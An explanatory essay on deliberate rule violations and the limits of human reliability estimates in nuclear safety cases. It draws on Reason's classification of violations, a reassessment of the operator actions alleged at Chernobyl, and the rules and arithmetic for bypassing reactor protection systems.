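# Deliberate departures from procedure and the limits of human reliability claims in nuclear safety cases

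## Rule-breaking, human error and reliability claims in nuclear safety cases

Nuclear installations depend on people as well as equipment for their safety. Operators respond to alarms, and maintenance crews return valves to the right position after a test. A company that runs an installation must justify this reliance on people in writing, and it often estimates the probability that they will fail. The estimate usually covers mistakes, where someone tries to do the task and gets it wrong. People also break rules on purpose, mostly to get a job done and without meaning any harm, and the standard methods for estimating human failure are much less useful for these deliberate departures.

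### Claims about people

In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the nuclear safety regulator, requires a written safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide its inspectors have used since June 2026, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. A safety case may cover a whole site or a single modification to one plant. The argument consists of claims, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. ONR's example of a claim is that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier against the release of fission products, in normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate. Evidence can include calculations, test results and data on human performance.

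A human-based safety claim is a claim that someone will carry out an action that matters to safety or will keep to an administrative control, which is a safety measure put into effect by people rather than equipment. ONR's assessment principles, which ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) reproduces for inspectors, allow a company to count an operator's action as part of a safety measure only if the operator has enough time, adequate information for diagnosing the fault and suitable training. At an existing plant, the company may do this only if there are also written procedures "and compliance with them is assured".

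Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies the human actions on which safety depends and assesses how they might fail. The analyst breaks each task into steps, asks what could go wrong at each one, and examines the conditions that help or hinder the person, such as workload, the layout of the controls, training and the quality of the procedure. ONR classifies the actions by their place in the accident sequence. Type A actions come before any fault, during maintenance, testing and calibration, where an error can leave a safety system unable to work when needed and may go unnoticed for months. Type B actions are those in normal operation or maintenance where an error starts a fault. Type C actions are people's responses once a fault has begun.

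The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania involved all three types, judging by the account in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009). Maintenance staff had disabled the emergency feedwater supply, so the steam generators went without cooling water (Type A). Workers used instrument air to unblock some resin beds, and this workaround tripped the reactor (Type B). The operators then misunderstood the state of the plant and took steps that made matters much worse (Type C). Analysts call a harmful step like this an error of commission, as opposed to the omission of a required step. The word "error" does not quite fit the workaround, since the workers used it on purpose.

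### From an action to an accident frequency

Many safety cases also estimate the probability of these failures. Probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) models how equipment and human failures combine to cause accidents, and estimates how often those accidents would occur. Analysts draw an event tree, which starts from a fault and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. For each safeguard, they draw a fault tree, which traces the ways it could fail down to single events, such as a pump that does not start, a valve that someone left shut, or an operator who misses an alarm. They assign each human event a human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that the person fails at the action when it is needed.

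A calculation with invented figures shows what an HEP does. Suppose that a plant loses its normal cooling once in a hundred years, that the automatic backup fails once in a thousand demands, and that the operator who should then start a pump by hand fails once in a hundred. The frequency with which all three go wrong is

10⁻² per year × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per year,

or once in ten million years. Without credit for the operator the figure would be a hundred times higher.

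Multiplying in this way is correct only if the failures are independent, and human failures often are not. An operator who has misread a gauge and missed one action will probably miss a second action that depends on the same gauge, so the second HEP might be one in two rather than one in a hundred. Analysts therefore use conditional HEPs, which give the chance of a second failure once the first has happened. They then apply a human performance limiting value, a minimum for the combined probability of human failure in one accident sequence. This minimum allows for influences that affect many actions at once, such as a high workload across a team or the organisation's culture. ONR suggests looking more closely at any single or combined HEP below one in 100,000.

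Reactor safety studies have relied on human error probabilities (HEPs) from the start. Hamza points out in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that in WASH-1400, the first such study, the frequency of one accident sequence that could release radioactivity relied heavily on the chance that operators would align systems properly. HEPs can also look more certain than they are. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, warns of companies that give precise and usually very low probabilities of human failure without recording their assumptions or data sources. ONR adds that operating experience is a doubtful basis for an HEP when used alone, because plants may under-report failures. People who have broken a rule have more reason than most not to report it.

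### Errors and violations

ONR defines a human error as an unintended action or decision that deviates from an accepted standard. A violation is a "deliberate, but not malicious" departure from a set rule, procedure or standard, so the term excludes sabotage.

*Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) gives industrial examples of several kinds of error. Pressing the wrong one of two identical buttons is a slip, forgetting to replace a gasket is a lapse, and misreading a pattern of alarms and acting on the wrong diagnosis is a mistake. People tend to catch their own slips quickly and their lapses less easily. They tend to catch mistakes late, if at all, because they believe they are doing the right thing. Someone who commits a violation, by contrast, already knows that they have departed from the procedure, so an alarm or checklist that only reminds them of this gives them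 no new information.

In practice, people use the term "violation" less consistently than the definition suggests. Hudson and colleagues also count "unintentional violations", by people who do not know or understand the rule; under ONR's wording these are errors. They also note that people call a deliberate departure a violation when it goes wrong and initiative when it succeeds. Accident files will therefore contain mostly departures that ended badly. Sometimes departing from procedure is plainly the better choice. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, the emergency procedure sent people to muster in the accommodation block, which stood in the path of the later fireball. Most of those who obeyed died, and the survivors included divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down towards the sea.

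### Reason's types of violation

The applied psychologist James Reason (1938–2025) took up the subject because of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In *James Reason*, a memoir for the British Academy, Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues see his work on risk management and organisational safety as his lasting contribution. Reason set out his types of violation in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*.

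Routine violations are habitual shortcuts, and they are common where the procedure is clumsy and people are largely indifferent to violations. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks across the grass in a city park, which show the routes that walkers prefer to the architect's paths. Optimising violations serve some purpose other than the task, such as excitement or relief from boredom. Mariners on dull voyages have sailed too close to approaching vessels to show off their ship-handling, which contributed to several collisions.

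Situational violations, which Reason also calls necessary violations, occur when the workplace makes it hard or impossible to do the job within the rules. His example is the British Rail shunter, who coupled wagons together. The rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed one set towards another. They had to wait until everything had stopped before getting down to make the coupling. On some wagons, however, the shackle was too short to reach when the buffers were fully extended. The shunter could connect these wagons only at the moment of contact, when the impact briefly compressed the buffers, so he had to be standing between them as they met. In British Rail's last years, before 1994, the buffers trapped and killed a number of shunters each year. British Rail had research done on the problem, which Free carried out at the University of Manchester (*The Role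 of Procedural Violations in Railway Accidents*, 1994).

Exceptional violations happen in rare or novel circumstances. For example, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into the inspection pit and collapses in hydrogen sulphide fumes. The other is trained to radio for help and stay out, but jumps in to rescue his colleague, and the fumes overcome him too. Reason notes that this has happened more than once.

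Situational rule-breaking matters most for a safety case because it can happen even when nobody is careless or bored. Reason traces it to the way rule books grow. After each incident, managers amend the procedures to forbid the actions that contributed to it, so the range of permitted actions shrinks over the years. The range of actions people need to finish the work on time may not shrink with it. Situational rule-breaking can also become routine, since workers who first break a rule out of necessity often find that the new way is easier.

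### Weighing costs and benefits

Reason describes the decision to violate a procedure as a balance sheet of expected gains and losses. The violation can make the work easier and quicker, and help the person finish the job and meet the deadline. It may also be exciting, or give the person a chance to display skill or look tough. But it could cause an accident that injures the person or someone else and wrecks equipment that is expensive to repair. The person may also be punished, lose a job or a promotion, or lose the approval of friends.

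The benefits of departing from procedure are immediate and close to certain. The bad consequences seem remote, and each departure that passes without harm makes them seem more so. In Reason's view, managers would do better to make compliance more attractive, with procedures that describe the quickest workable way of doing the task, than to supervise more closely and impose stiffer penalties.

He has some evidence for this from a study of 182 workers on a North Sea offshore platform. Four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in violations: whether workers expected to have to bend the rules, whether they felt skilled enough to work without them, whether they saw opportunities for short cuts, and how well planned the work was. A rival model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20 per cent, and adding it to the first model raised the total only to 67 per cent. This is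 one study in one industry and it relies on self-reports, but it suggests that workers break rules largely because of the job and their confidence in their own skill.

### What the probability leaves out

A human error probability (HEP) is the chance that a person who is trying to follow the task will fail. Analysts estimate it by examining conditions that make the task easier or harder, such as the clarity of a display or the time available. A violation depends on whether the person wants to follow the task as written, which a clear display does not change. HSE's *Improving compliance with safety critical procedures* responded to a similar imbalance across industry, where specialists had worked on classifying and quantifying accidental errors but managers had little practical advice on deliberate breaches. ONR expects nuclear companies to look for foreseeable violations as well as errors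 when they analyse a task, but it is harder to estimate the probability of a violation than to identify one.

The shunter example shows why. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst estimates that he forgets to wait for the wagons to stop once in a thousand couplings, and that one coupling in fifty involves a short shackle. With a short shackle, he is almost certain to step in early, because he has no other immediate way to make the connection. Early entry then happens about twenty times as often as the HEP suggests, even if the analyst's estimate of forgetting is exactly right. The missing information is about the wagons and the rule, so studying the shunter's memory would not reveal it.

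One choice can also defeat several safeguards at once. If a crew accidentally misses each of three checks once in a hundred times, and the failures are independent, it misses all three once in a million times. But if, on one shift in a thousand, the crew is behind schedule and decides to skip all three, the combined probability rises to roughly one in a thousand. Even a floor of one in 100,000 on that probability would understate it a hundredfold. Conditional HEPs could in principle capture this, but analysts normally look for links such as the same staff, similar tasks, closeness in time or place, and shared displays or cues, which are easier to see on a task diagram than a shared reason for skipping the checks.

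A violation also makes later errors more dangerous. Reason argues that the shunters were killed by the errors they made while between the wagons, not by stepping between them. A stumble that would cause a bruise beside a stationary wagon can be fatal between closing buffers. Hudson and colleagues express this as a formula, violation plus error equals disaster, and add that somebody else often makes the error. A person who skips an electrical isolation almost always assumes that everyone around them will do the right thing, but has no control over a colleague who switches on the wrong equipment.

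A survey of 1,656 drivers, cited by Hudson and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Drivers who reported more violations had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and exposure. The tendency to make errors or have lapses did not predict accidents. Driving is very different from working in a control room, and people may remember their violations better than their slips. But if the pattern holds at all in a nuclear plant, it affects the ordinary HEPs too. Analysts estimate those for people who are following the procedure with the other safeguards in place. After a violation, people may be doing something they have never practised, which makes them more likely to err, and they may have just removed the barrier that would have caught the error.

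## Chernobyl in 1986 and the disputed list of operator violations

Chernobyl drew Reason to the subject of violations, and it is still the usual example of what deliberate rule-breaking can do at a nuclear plant. On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed the reactor of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, during a test of safety equipment. That August, Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the main cause was an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the unit's staff. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this plausible and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it. The group's later report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), known as INSAG-7, withdrew several of the accusations and reproduced two Soviet reports from 1991. Some of the alleged violations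 had broken no rule, and the procedures had required one of them.

### Why the reactor was unstable

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water boils in vertical tubes that run through a block of graphite seven metres high. The graphite slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. The water carries heat away and absorbs some neutrons. When more of the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power tends to rise and make more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being the steam bubbles. Other effects kept it in check near full power but could not at low power, and the designers had made no calculations for anything below half power.

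Operators controlled the reactor with 211 neutron-absorbing rods, most of which they lowered into the core from above. The operating reactivity margin is the amount of absorbing capacity in the core at a given moment, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. The procedures required the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods, and an immediate shutdown at 15. Operators understood the margin as a reserve for keeping the power even across a very large core. Nobody had explained to them that with fewer rods in the core, the void coefficient grew and the emergency shutdown worked less well.

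The second effect came from the design of the rods. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when the rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core rose before the absorber reached it. In calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods strongly reduced the chain reaction, but one with a margin of seven sped it up for the first eight seconds.

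The designers had known of this since late 1983, when it appeared in start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4. In 1984 the chief design organisation told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods, but the operating procedures never included the limit.

### The test of 25 and 26 April

When a plant loses its outside electricity supply, the cooling pumps need another source of power until the diesel generators start. The designers of Unit 4 meant to draw that power from a turbine as it slowed down. The plant should have tested this before the unit went into service in December 1983. Attempts in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had not produced a satisfactory result. Staff planned another for April 1986, while reducing the reactor's power ahead of a maintenance shutdown. The test programme specified that the reactor should be producing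 700 MW of heat, compared with 3,200 MW at full power.

The operators began to reduce the power at 01:06 on 25 April and had halved it before 04:00. Xenon, which absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel for some hours after such a reduction, so the operators had to raise control rods to keep the reactor going. By 07:10 the reactivity margin calculated by the computer had dropped from 31 rods to 13.2. At 14:00 they isolated the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required. The grid dispatcher in Kiev then asked the plant to keep generating, and the reactor stayed at half power until 23:10. By then the xenon had passed its peak and the margin had recovered to 26 rods, but the test now fell to the night shift.

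At 00:28, while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 MW to about 30 MW. The staff raised more rods but could only bring the power back up to 200 MW, and decided to run the test at that level. At 00:43 they blocked the signal that would have shut the reactor down if both turbines stopped. Shortly after one o'clock they started two more pumps, so that all eight were running.

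The test began at 01:23:04, when the staff cut off steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed down with it. For the next 36 seconds the instruments recorded nothing that called for action. At 01:23:40 the senior reactor control engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a runaway rise in power. Fuel channels burst and the control rods jammed about half-way down, and the engineer's log entry for 01:24 reads "Severe shocks".

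INSAG thinks the descending rods were probably decisive but does not rule out other triggers, such as a failing pump. The Soviet commission that wrote the first of the two 1991 reports, chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, went further and concluded that pressing the shutdown button started the accident. If the commission is right, the action that every operator learns as the safe response set off the explosion.

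### The accusations one by one

In 1986 INSAG described the blocking of the emergency core cooling system as a violation. But the plant's rules let the chief engineer authorise it, he had done so, and it was a step in the approved test programme. INSAG still objected to how long it lasted. The system was out of service for about 11 hours before the accident. The reactor was at half power for most of that time, and nobody had planned to run it that way. In INSAG-7 the group took this as a sign that the staff regarded the disabling of protection rather lightly.

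The Shteynberg commission nevertheless kept the disconnection on its own list of violations. It relied on a clause that required the system to be ready when the cooling circuit passed 100 °C, although that clause concerned heating the circuit up after maintenance. Two sets of experts reading the same documents therefore disagreed about whether a rule had been broken. They agreed that the disconnection made no difference to the accident, since no signal to start the system came.

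The accusation about low power had weaker support. INSAG-1 stated that normal safety procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 MW, based on what Soviet experts had said in conversation during the week after the Vienna meeting. The design, regulations and operating instructions contained no such ban. The commission even found that the procedures required operators to reduce power to 200–300 MW after certain grid faults, and set no limit on how long they could stay there. The staff did depart from the test programme, which specified 700 MW.

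INSAG had also attributed the sudden fall in power at 00:28 to operator error, but had dropped this by 1992 because the commission could not establish the cause and the control system may have malfunctioned. It is harder to say whether the staff were allowed to raise the power again. After a short shutdown from a low power level, the procedures allowed a restart only if the margin beforehand had been at least 30 rods, and at midnight it was about 24. But the procedures defined a shutdown as a reduction of power "to zero" without specifying which measure of power applied. The instruments that count neutrons showed zero for about five minutes, while the reactor was still producing about 30 MW of heat. The commission concluded that the staff broke the rule if "power" referred to the neutron reading, but not if it referred to heat output.

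Two of the accusations concerned automatic trips, the signals that shut the reactor down without operator action. Staff at Unit 4 could easily disable a trip or suppress an alarm, usually by connecting a jumper wire between accessible terminals, and the operating procedures permitted this in some circumstances. Soviet officials later told INSAG that they had introduced a two-key system for such bypasses. INSAG had stated in 1986 that the two-turbine trip would have saved the reactor if the staff had left it connected. According to the revised finding, the procedures required staff to block the trip at such low power, and a working trip would have sent the rods down as soon as the turbine stopped. The explosion might then have come about half a minute earlier.

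The other trip responds to a low water level in the drums that separate steam from water. INSAG had reported it as disabled, but the staff had left it set at −1,100 mm, breaking a rule that required them to switch it by hand to −600 mm. The level then fell below −600 mm without shutting the reactor down. The commission suspected that any emergency shutdown from about 00:30 would have damaged the core, so obeying the rule might not have prevented the disaster. The designers had chosen manual switching because an automatic change of setting could have caused unwanted shutdowns. The commission saw this choice as part of a habit of giving safety functions to the operator so that the plant could keep generating.

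No document prohibited running all eight pumps, and the test programme called for it. The flow through some of them exceeded the procedural limit of 7,000 cubic metres an hour, reaching as much as 7,500. The pumps kept working normally until the power surge, and the commission thought the extra flow, if anything, held the surge back.

INSAG upheld the accusation that the operators breached the required reactivity margin, and came to regard the breach as much more serious than it had in 1986. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle, and had no alarm connected to it. The best figure for the margin just before the test, six to eight rods, was calculated after the accident. INSAG thinks the operator probably knew that xenon was reducing the margin, but not what the margin was during the critical part of the test.

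Under ONR's definition, the breach may have been a violation on 25 April and an error the next day. On 25 April the reactor ran from about 07:00 to 13:30 with a margin of 15 rods or less, although the procedures required a shutdown at that level. The commission assumed that the staff did this deliberately. They had some excuse, because the computer was leaving 12 partly inserted rods out of its calculation, and a log entry recorded this. On the night of the accident they probably crossed the limit without realising it. But they chose to carry on without an up-to-date figure, and neither "error" nor "violation" fits that choice well.

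### Dyatlov's defence and INSAG's answer

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer for operations, was the senior officer present that night and later served four years in prison. Dyatlov (1991), in *How it was*, argued that the staff should be judged by the documents and knowledge they had at the time. On that basis he admitted one real mistake, overlooking the fall in the reactivity margin below 15 rods. He also conceded the wrong setting on the water-level trip and the excessive flow in two or three pumps. In his view none of this explains the explosion, because the reactor would have exploded even if the staff had cancelled the test at the last minute and shut it down.

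He returned to the argument in a reply to INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that the control engineer pressed the button in calm conditions, because the work was finished and it was time to shut down. He also recalled that RBMK operators had earlier seen alarms for excessive power just after emergency shutdowns. They had dismissed the alarms as spurious because they thought a shutdown could not raise the power. He now believed that the surges had been real and that other reactors had come close to the same accident.

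Dyatlov had an obvious interest in this version, but the Shteynberg commission reached many of the same conclusions. It found that the design broke several Soviet safety regulations, and that the staff did not know that a low margin could make the emergency shutdown dangerous. Some of Dyatlov's opponents also had an interest in the dispute. The second Soviet report in INSAG-7, which listed the "unauthorized state" of the reactor among the three main causes, came from a group that included the heads of the institute that designed the reactor and the institute responsible for its scientific direction.

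INSAG accepted that the design mattered more than it had realised, but it still held the operators partly to blame. One of its two main criticisms was that they had raised almost all the rods so far that a shutdown would have been slow to take effect even with a sound rod design. INSAG thought that any responsible operator should avoid this by instinct. That judgement relies partly on hindsight, since no instruction at Chernobyl dealt with the position of the rods beyond the minimum margin, and other Soviet reactors allowed operators to raise their manual control rods completely.

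INSAG's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the reactor was in a very different condition from the one the programme assumed, and the staff changed the programme on the spot instead of stopping to have the change evaluated. Dyatlov's reply in NEI largely confirms this. He explained that he had written 700 MW into the programme himself because he expected the staff to be checking safety valves beforehand, which needed plenty of steam. When the power fell, he decided that 200 MW was enough. INSAG believed that the operators could not get back to 700 MW, but Dyatlov insisted that he had not tried to. By his own account, then, he altered a safety-related test on his own judgement in the middle of the night, and he saw no danger in it because he regarded the original figure as incidental.

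The Shteynberg commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, but added that nobody had done the studies to check. Dyatlov maintained that the reactor had no safe power level. It is therefore unclear how much his decision to run the test at lower power contributed to the explosion, but that decision is the clearest example in the sequence of a deliberate departure from an approved plan.

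### Were five of the seven actions deliberate?

Accounts of Chernobyl often repeat that five of the seven human actions that led to the accident were deliberate deviations from the rules. The figure fits the 1986 version of events. INSAG-7 reconsiders seven things that the staff did. In 1986 INSAG had presented five of them as breaches of rules, described the running of the pumps as unsatisfactory, and put the fall in power down to an operator's error. The same seven look different on the later evidence:

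| Action | Did it break a rule? | Was it deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the emergency core cooling | Disputed; the chief engineer had approved it | Yes |
| Running at 200 MW | No plant rule, but it departed from the test programme | Yes |
| Letting the power fall to 30 MW | No clear breach | No |
| Running with too small a margin | Yes | Probably on 25 April, probably not on 26 April |
| Blocking the two-turbine trip | No; the procedures required it | Yes |
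| Leaving the water-level trip at the wrong setting | Yes | Unknown |
| Running all eight pumps | Only in the flow through some of them | Unknown |

Only the decision to run the test at 200 MW was clearly both deliberate and a departure from what the staff were supposed to do. The total reaches the old figure of five only if every doubtful case is decided against the operators, and even then the list differs from the original. The old figure should not be used as evidence of how often nuclear operators deliberately break rules.

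### The double bind

Reason's account needs a similar correction. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, he argues that the operators were in a "double bind" because the task itself made violations inevitable. He says that some violations, such as disconnecting the emergency core cooling, were part of the plan, and that others were necessary so that the electrical engineers could repeat the test if the first attempt failed. He adds that after the power fell too low, almost everything the operators did was an exceptional violation. Reason was writing more than a decade after INSAG-7, but his account is still largely the 1986 one. Several of the actions he calls violations followed the procedures or the test programme.

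His main point holds when applied to the margin. Xenon built up after each large drop in power, and the staff could keep the reactor running only by raising rods. Once the margin fell to 15, they could not finish the test without breaking the rule. The plant had been trying to complete this test since 1982. The commission also described a system of rewards and penalties that taught operators to put planned output before safety, and a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal whatever the consequences.

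The operators' dilemma was worse than Reason suggests, because obeying the rule had become dangerous. If the margin fell to 15 rods while they were raising the reactor's power again, and kept falling, the procedures required them to drop all the rods. If the commission was right about the state of the core after 00:30, doing so would have caused the accident that the rule was meant to prevent.

### What a reliability analyst could have foreseen

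A human reliability analyst who studied the test programme in early 1986 could have found the conflict over the margin. The commission worked through a case in which the reactor is at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods and the automatic system cuts the power to 200–300 MW. Within about an hour, the margin could fall below 15 without any mistake or violation. An analyst who compared the xenon build-up with the planned reduction in power would have seen that the test was likely to push the margin below its limit, and that the size of the fall would depend on how long the reactor spent at each power level. As with Reason's shunter and the short shackle, the analyst could usefully have asked how often the work would put people in a position where they could not both finish it and keep the rule.

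Staff at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, had also been running with a margin well below 15 rods before an accident there in 1975. According to Dyatlov, that accident was the reason the regulations came to include limits on the margin. The operators at Chernobyl never learned the accident's real causes. It would not have been safe to assume that the Leningrad staff were unusually careless, since Soviet psychologists later compared the Chernobyl staff with those at other plants and found them typical.

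Ordinary methods would have caught some of the problem. An analyst who examines displays and available time would not give an operator much credit for keeping within a limit when the reading is 50 metres away and up to 15 minutes old. The jumper wires and hand-switched trip settings would have raised similar doubts. Dyatlov's decision to go ahead at 200 MW would have been harder to quantify. An analyst could have predicted that someone would want to rescue the test after a setback, and could have asked who had the authority to stop it. The Soviet experts disagreed even on whether such a test needed approval from outside the plant. The commission found no such requirement in the national regulations, while the second Soviet group quoted plant procedures requiring outside clearance of changes affecting nuclear safety.

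The explosion came after the operator pressed the shutdown button, which an event tree counts as a success. An analyst would have estimated the chance that the operator pressed it too late or not at all, and would have assumed that a prompt press ended the danger. No human error probability, however cautious, would have corrected this, because the mistake was in the assumption about what the rods would do. Letters that the design institutes wrote in 1983 and 1984 contained the information that could have corrected it. To find that information, the analyst would have had to ask how the reactor behaved outside the limits in its procedures, and nobody had done that analysis for the state Unit 4 was in at 01:23.

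## Rules for switching off nuclear safety systems since Chernobyl

Staff at Chernobyl's Unit 4 could disable an automatic trip with a piece of wire, and in one case the procedures required them to block a trip. Every nuclear plant needs a way to switch off parts of its protection. Since the accident, regulators have concentrated on who may do this, how and for how long, and whether other people can tell that it has been done.

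### Why plants disable protection

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as pressure and coolant flow, and shuts the reactor down when one of them goes out of range. It usually has several channels, each with its own sensor, and acts when enough of them agree. Technicians have to test the channels while the reactor is running, and a channel under test may be unable to do its job. Sensors also fail, and the company may want to keep generating electricity until someone can replace them. During start-up, some readings are outside the range that is normal at full power, so shutdown limits set for full power would stop the reactor before it reached that level.

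Switching off one kind of protection sometimes makes a nuclear plant safer. Emergency pumps have devices that stop them when they detect a fault in the machine. *Issue 110 equipment protective devices engineered safety features*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that keeping a pump running in an emergency matters more than protecting it from damage, so the control system automatically bypasses the less essential devices and only sounds an alarm. A signal that nobody can bypass may also be a hazard. In 1997 the operators of Crystal River Unit 3 found that they could not have cancelled an emergency start signal in one hypothetical accident. According to the NRC, certain injection valves would then have stayed open.

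ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) gives inspectors working definitions, but warns that what one plant calls a veto, another may call a bypass or an override. A veto temporarily suspends a function for a planned activity such as maintenance, usually by holding the equipment's output in the state that does not cause a trip. An inhibit has the same effect but comes on automatically when the plant is in a particular mode. A bypass sends the signal around a piece of equipment, and is one way of applying a veto or an inhibit. An operator uses an override to stop an automatic action by hand, for instance under an emergency procedure. ONR does not define "defeat", which describes the result, whatever method the operator used. The word appears in a standard from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, which requires designers to minimise the likelihood that operators could defeat the protection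 system.

By these definitions, the two-turbine trip at Chernobyl should have had an inhibit. A modern design would block such a trip automatically at low power and restore it when power rose.

### The American response

After Chernobyl, the NRC drew up a list of lessons for American reactors. One item, described in the NRC's *Task CH1*, dealt with bypassing safety systems, which the NRC called a key part of the cause of the accident. Under this item, NRC staff were to take Chernobyl into account in their ongoing revision of Regulatory Guide 1.47, which describes an acceptable way of showing in the control room that part of a safety system is bypassed or out of action. The US Atomic Energy Commission had published the guide in May 1973, according to the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. The underlying requirement came from an industry standard and covered equipment that plant staff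 had deliberately put out of action, as the NRC reminded one utility in a letter, *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (1984).

The Chernobyl item had a narrower aim than its title suggests. The NRC wanted to stop staff from inadvertently bypassing a whole safety function, for example by taking one division of a system out for maintenance while another was already out for testing. A better display helps prevent that kind of mistake, but the staff at Chernobyl knew which systems they had switched off.

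NRC published the revised guide in February 2010, almost 24 years after the accident. NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010) listed the design criteria behind the guide and did not mention Chernobyl. In 2011 NRC confirmed that its programme for generic safety issues would take no further action on the Chernobyl item. Staff had classed the item as a "licensing issue" because they expected it to add to their knowledge, and under the programme's rules licensing issues were not safety issues. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* of November 2015 found nothing to change in the guide.

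Not all older plants had the display. After Three Mile Island, NRC considered whether to require them to install one. NRC's *Task I.D* sets out the calculation. Analysts assumed that the display would reduce operator error by about 2 per cent on average. At a representative reactor, this would lower the frequency of core melt by 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or a little less than one in a million. Installation would cost $644,500 per plant, and the total for 71 reactors came to $48.6 million. NRC gave the issue medium priority and closed it without new requirements. It acknowledged that the result depended heavily on the 2 per cent assumption. The analysts were considering errors such as a valve left in the wrong position after maintenance, so their estimate did not include any benefit from exposing a deliberate bypass.

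### The British rules

In Britain, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) call for safety systems designed so that operators can start them but cannot cancel their action when they are working correctly. Nobody should have a readily available way to alter a system's logic or trip settings except through secure, purpose-built facilities for maintenance and testing. Companies should avoid taking any safety function out of service. If they cannot avoid it, the safety case must show that they will still control the hazard, and only one of several redundant sub-systems may be out of service at a time.

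These principles guide inspectors' judgements, but Licence Condition 27 is legally binding. It forbids a company to run, inspect, maintain or test a plant without enough safety devices of the right kind, correctly connected and working. These include relief valves, backup diesel generators and fire suppression systems. An authorised bypass can comply, because the safety case can establish that the remaining equipment is sufficient for a given state of the plant. The condition does not distinguish between errors and violations. If a disconnected circuit leaves too little protection, the company is in breach whether a technician forgot to reconnect it or a shift manager ordered it off to save time.

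ONR's *LC 27* (2025) tells inspectors how to check compliance. They should find out which safety devices the plant needs in each state, and whether its instructions require staff to confirm that those devices are available before the plant enters that state. They should talk to the people who do the work as well as to managers, and test whether the records are true. If a company has used a substitute for an unavailable device, inspectors should make sure that it gives broadly equivalent protection.

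### What a bypass does to the numbers

Suppose that a protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. This puts it in the middle of ONR's Class 1, the most reliable class, which covers probabilities of failure from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Now suppose that staff bypass the whole system for eight hours a year. It is then unavailable for 8/8,760 of the time, and the chance that it will not work when needed is

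8/8,760 + 0.0001 ≈ 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.001,

or about ten times the original figure. The same calculation for other periods gives:

| Time bypassed per year | Chance that the system does not work when needed | Compared with no bypass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 53 minutes | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 8 hours | 0.001 | 10 times |
| 1 week | 0.019 | 190 times |

A company can allow for the eight hours if it knows about them. ONR expects the safety case to identify which equipment may be out of service together, and to include these combinations in the probabilistic safety analysis. If the week is unrecorded, the safety case still gives the system a failure probability of 0.0001, while its actual failure probability is in the range for Class 3, the least reliable class. Even if such a week happened once in ten years, the average failure probability would be about 0.002, or twenty times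 the claimed figure.

The row for 53 minutes matters most for claims about human reliability. Less than an hour a year of unrecorded bypass is enough to double a figure of 0.0001. Anyone who relies on that figure is therefore making an assumption about staff as well as about relays and sensors, namely that staff keep such bypasses to a few minutes a year.

An annual average also does not show when the risk occurs. The system cannot work during the bypassed week, so that week carries as much risk as about 190 years of normal operation. The calculation assumes that protection is no more likely to be needed during the bypass than at any other time. That is optimistic if people switch protection off for unusual tests or to get through an unstable period. At Chernobyl, the same test programme both called for the emergency cooling to be disconnected and put the reactor into an unusual state.

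Bypassing a single channel is less drastic but can still make a safety system much less reliable. If any two of a system's three channels can shut the reactor down, and each channel fails independently once in a hundred demands, the system fails about three times in 10,000 demands. If a technician vetoes one channel by holding it in the state that does not cause a trip, both of the others must work, and the system fails about 200 times in 10,000. For this reason ONR advises against any veto that leaves a system needing all its remaining channels. The technician could instead hold the channel in the tripped state, so that either of the others could shut the reactor down. But a single false signal would then also shut it down, so the operator has a commercial reason to prefer the untripped state, which is more dangerous.

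### What each control stops or reveals

A physical interlock stops people from doing something until conditions are safe. ONR's example is a shield door that will not open while there is strong gamma radiation behind it. Designers can also make it impossible to veto two channels at once. ONR wants no override at all on systems that shut a reactor down or keep it shut down. An interlock works equally well against carelessness and deliberate shortcuts, as long as staff cannot get at the wiring. ONR therefore wants staff to apply bypasses through built-in equipment rather than jumper leads.

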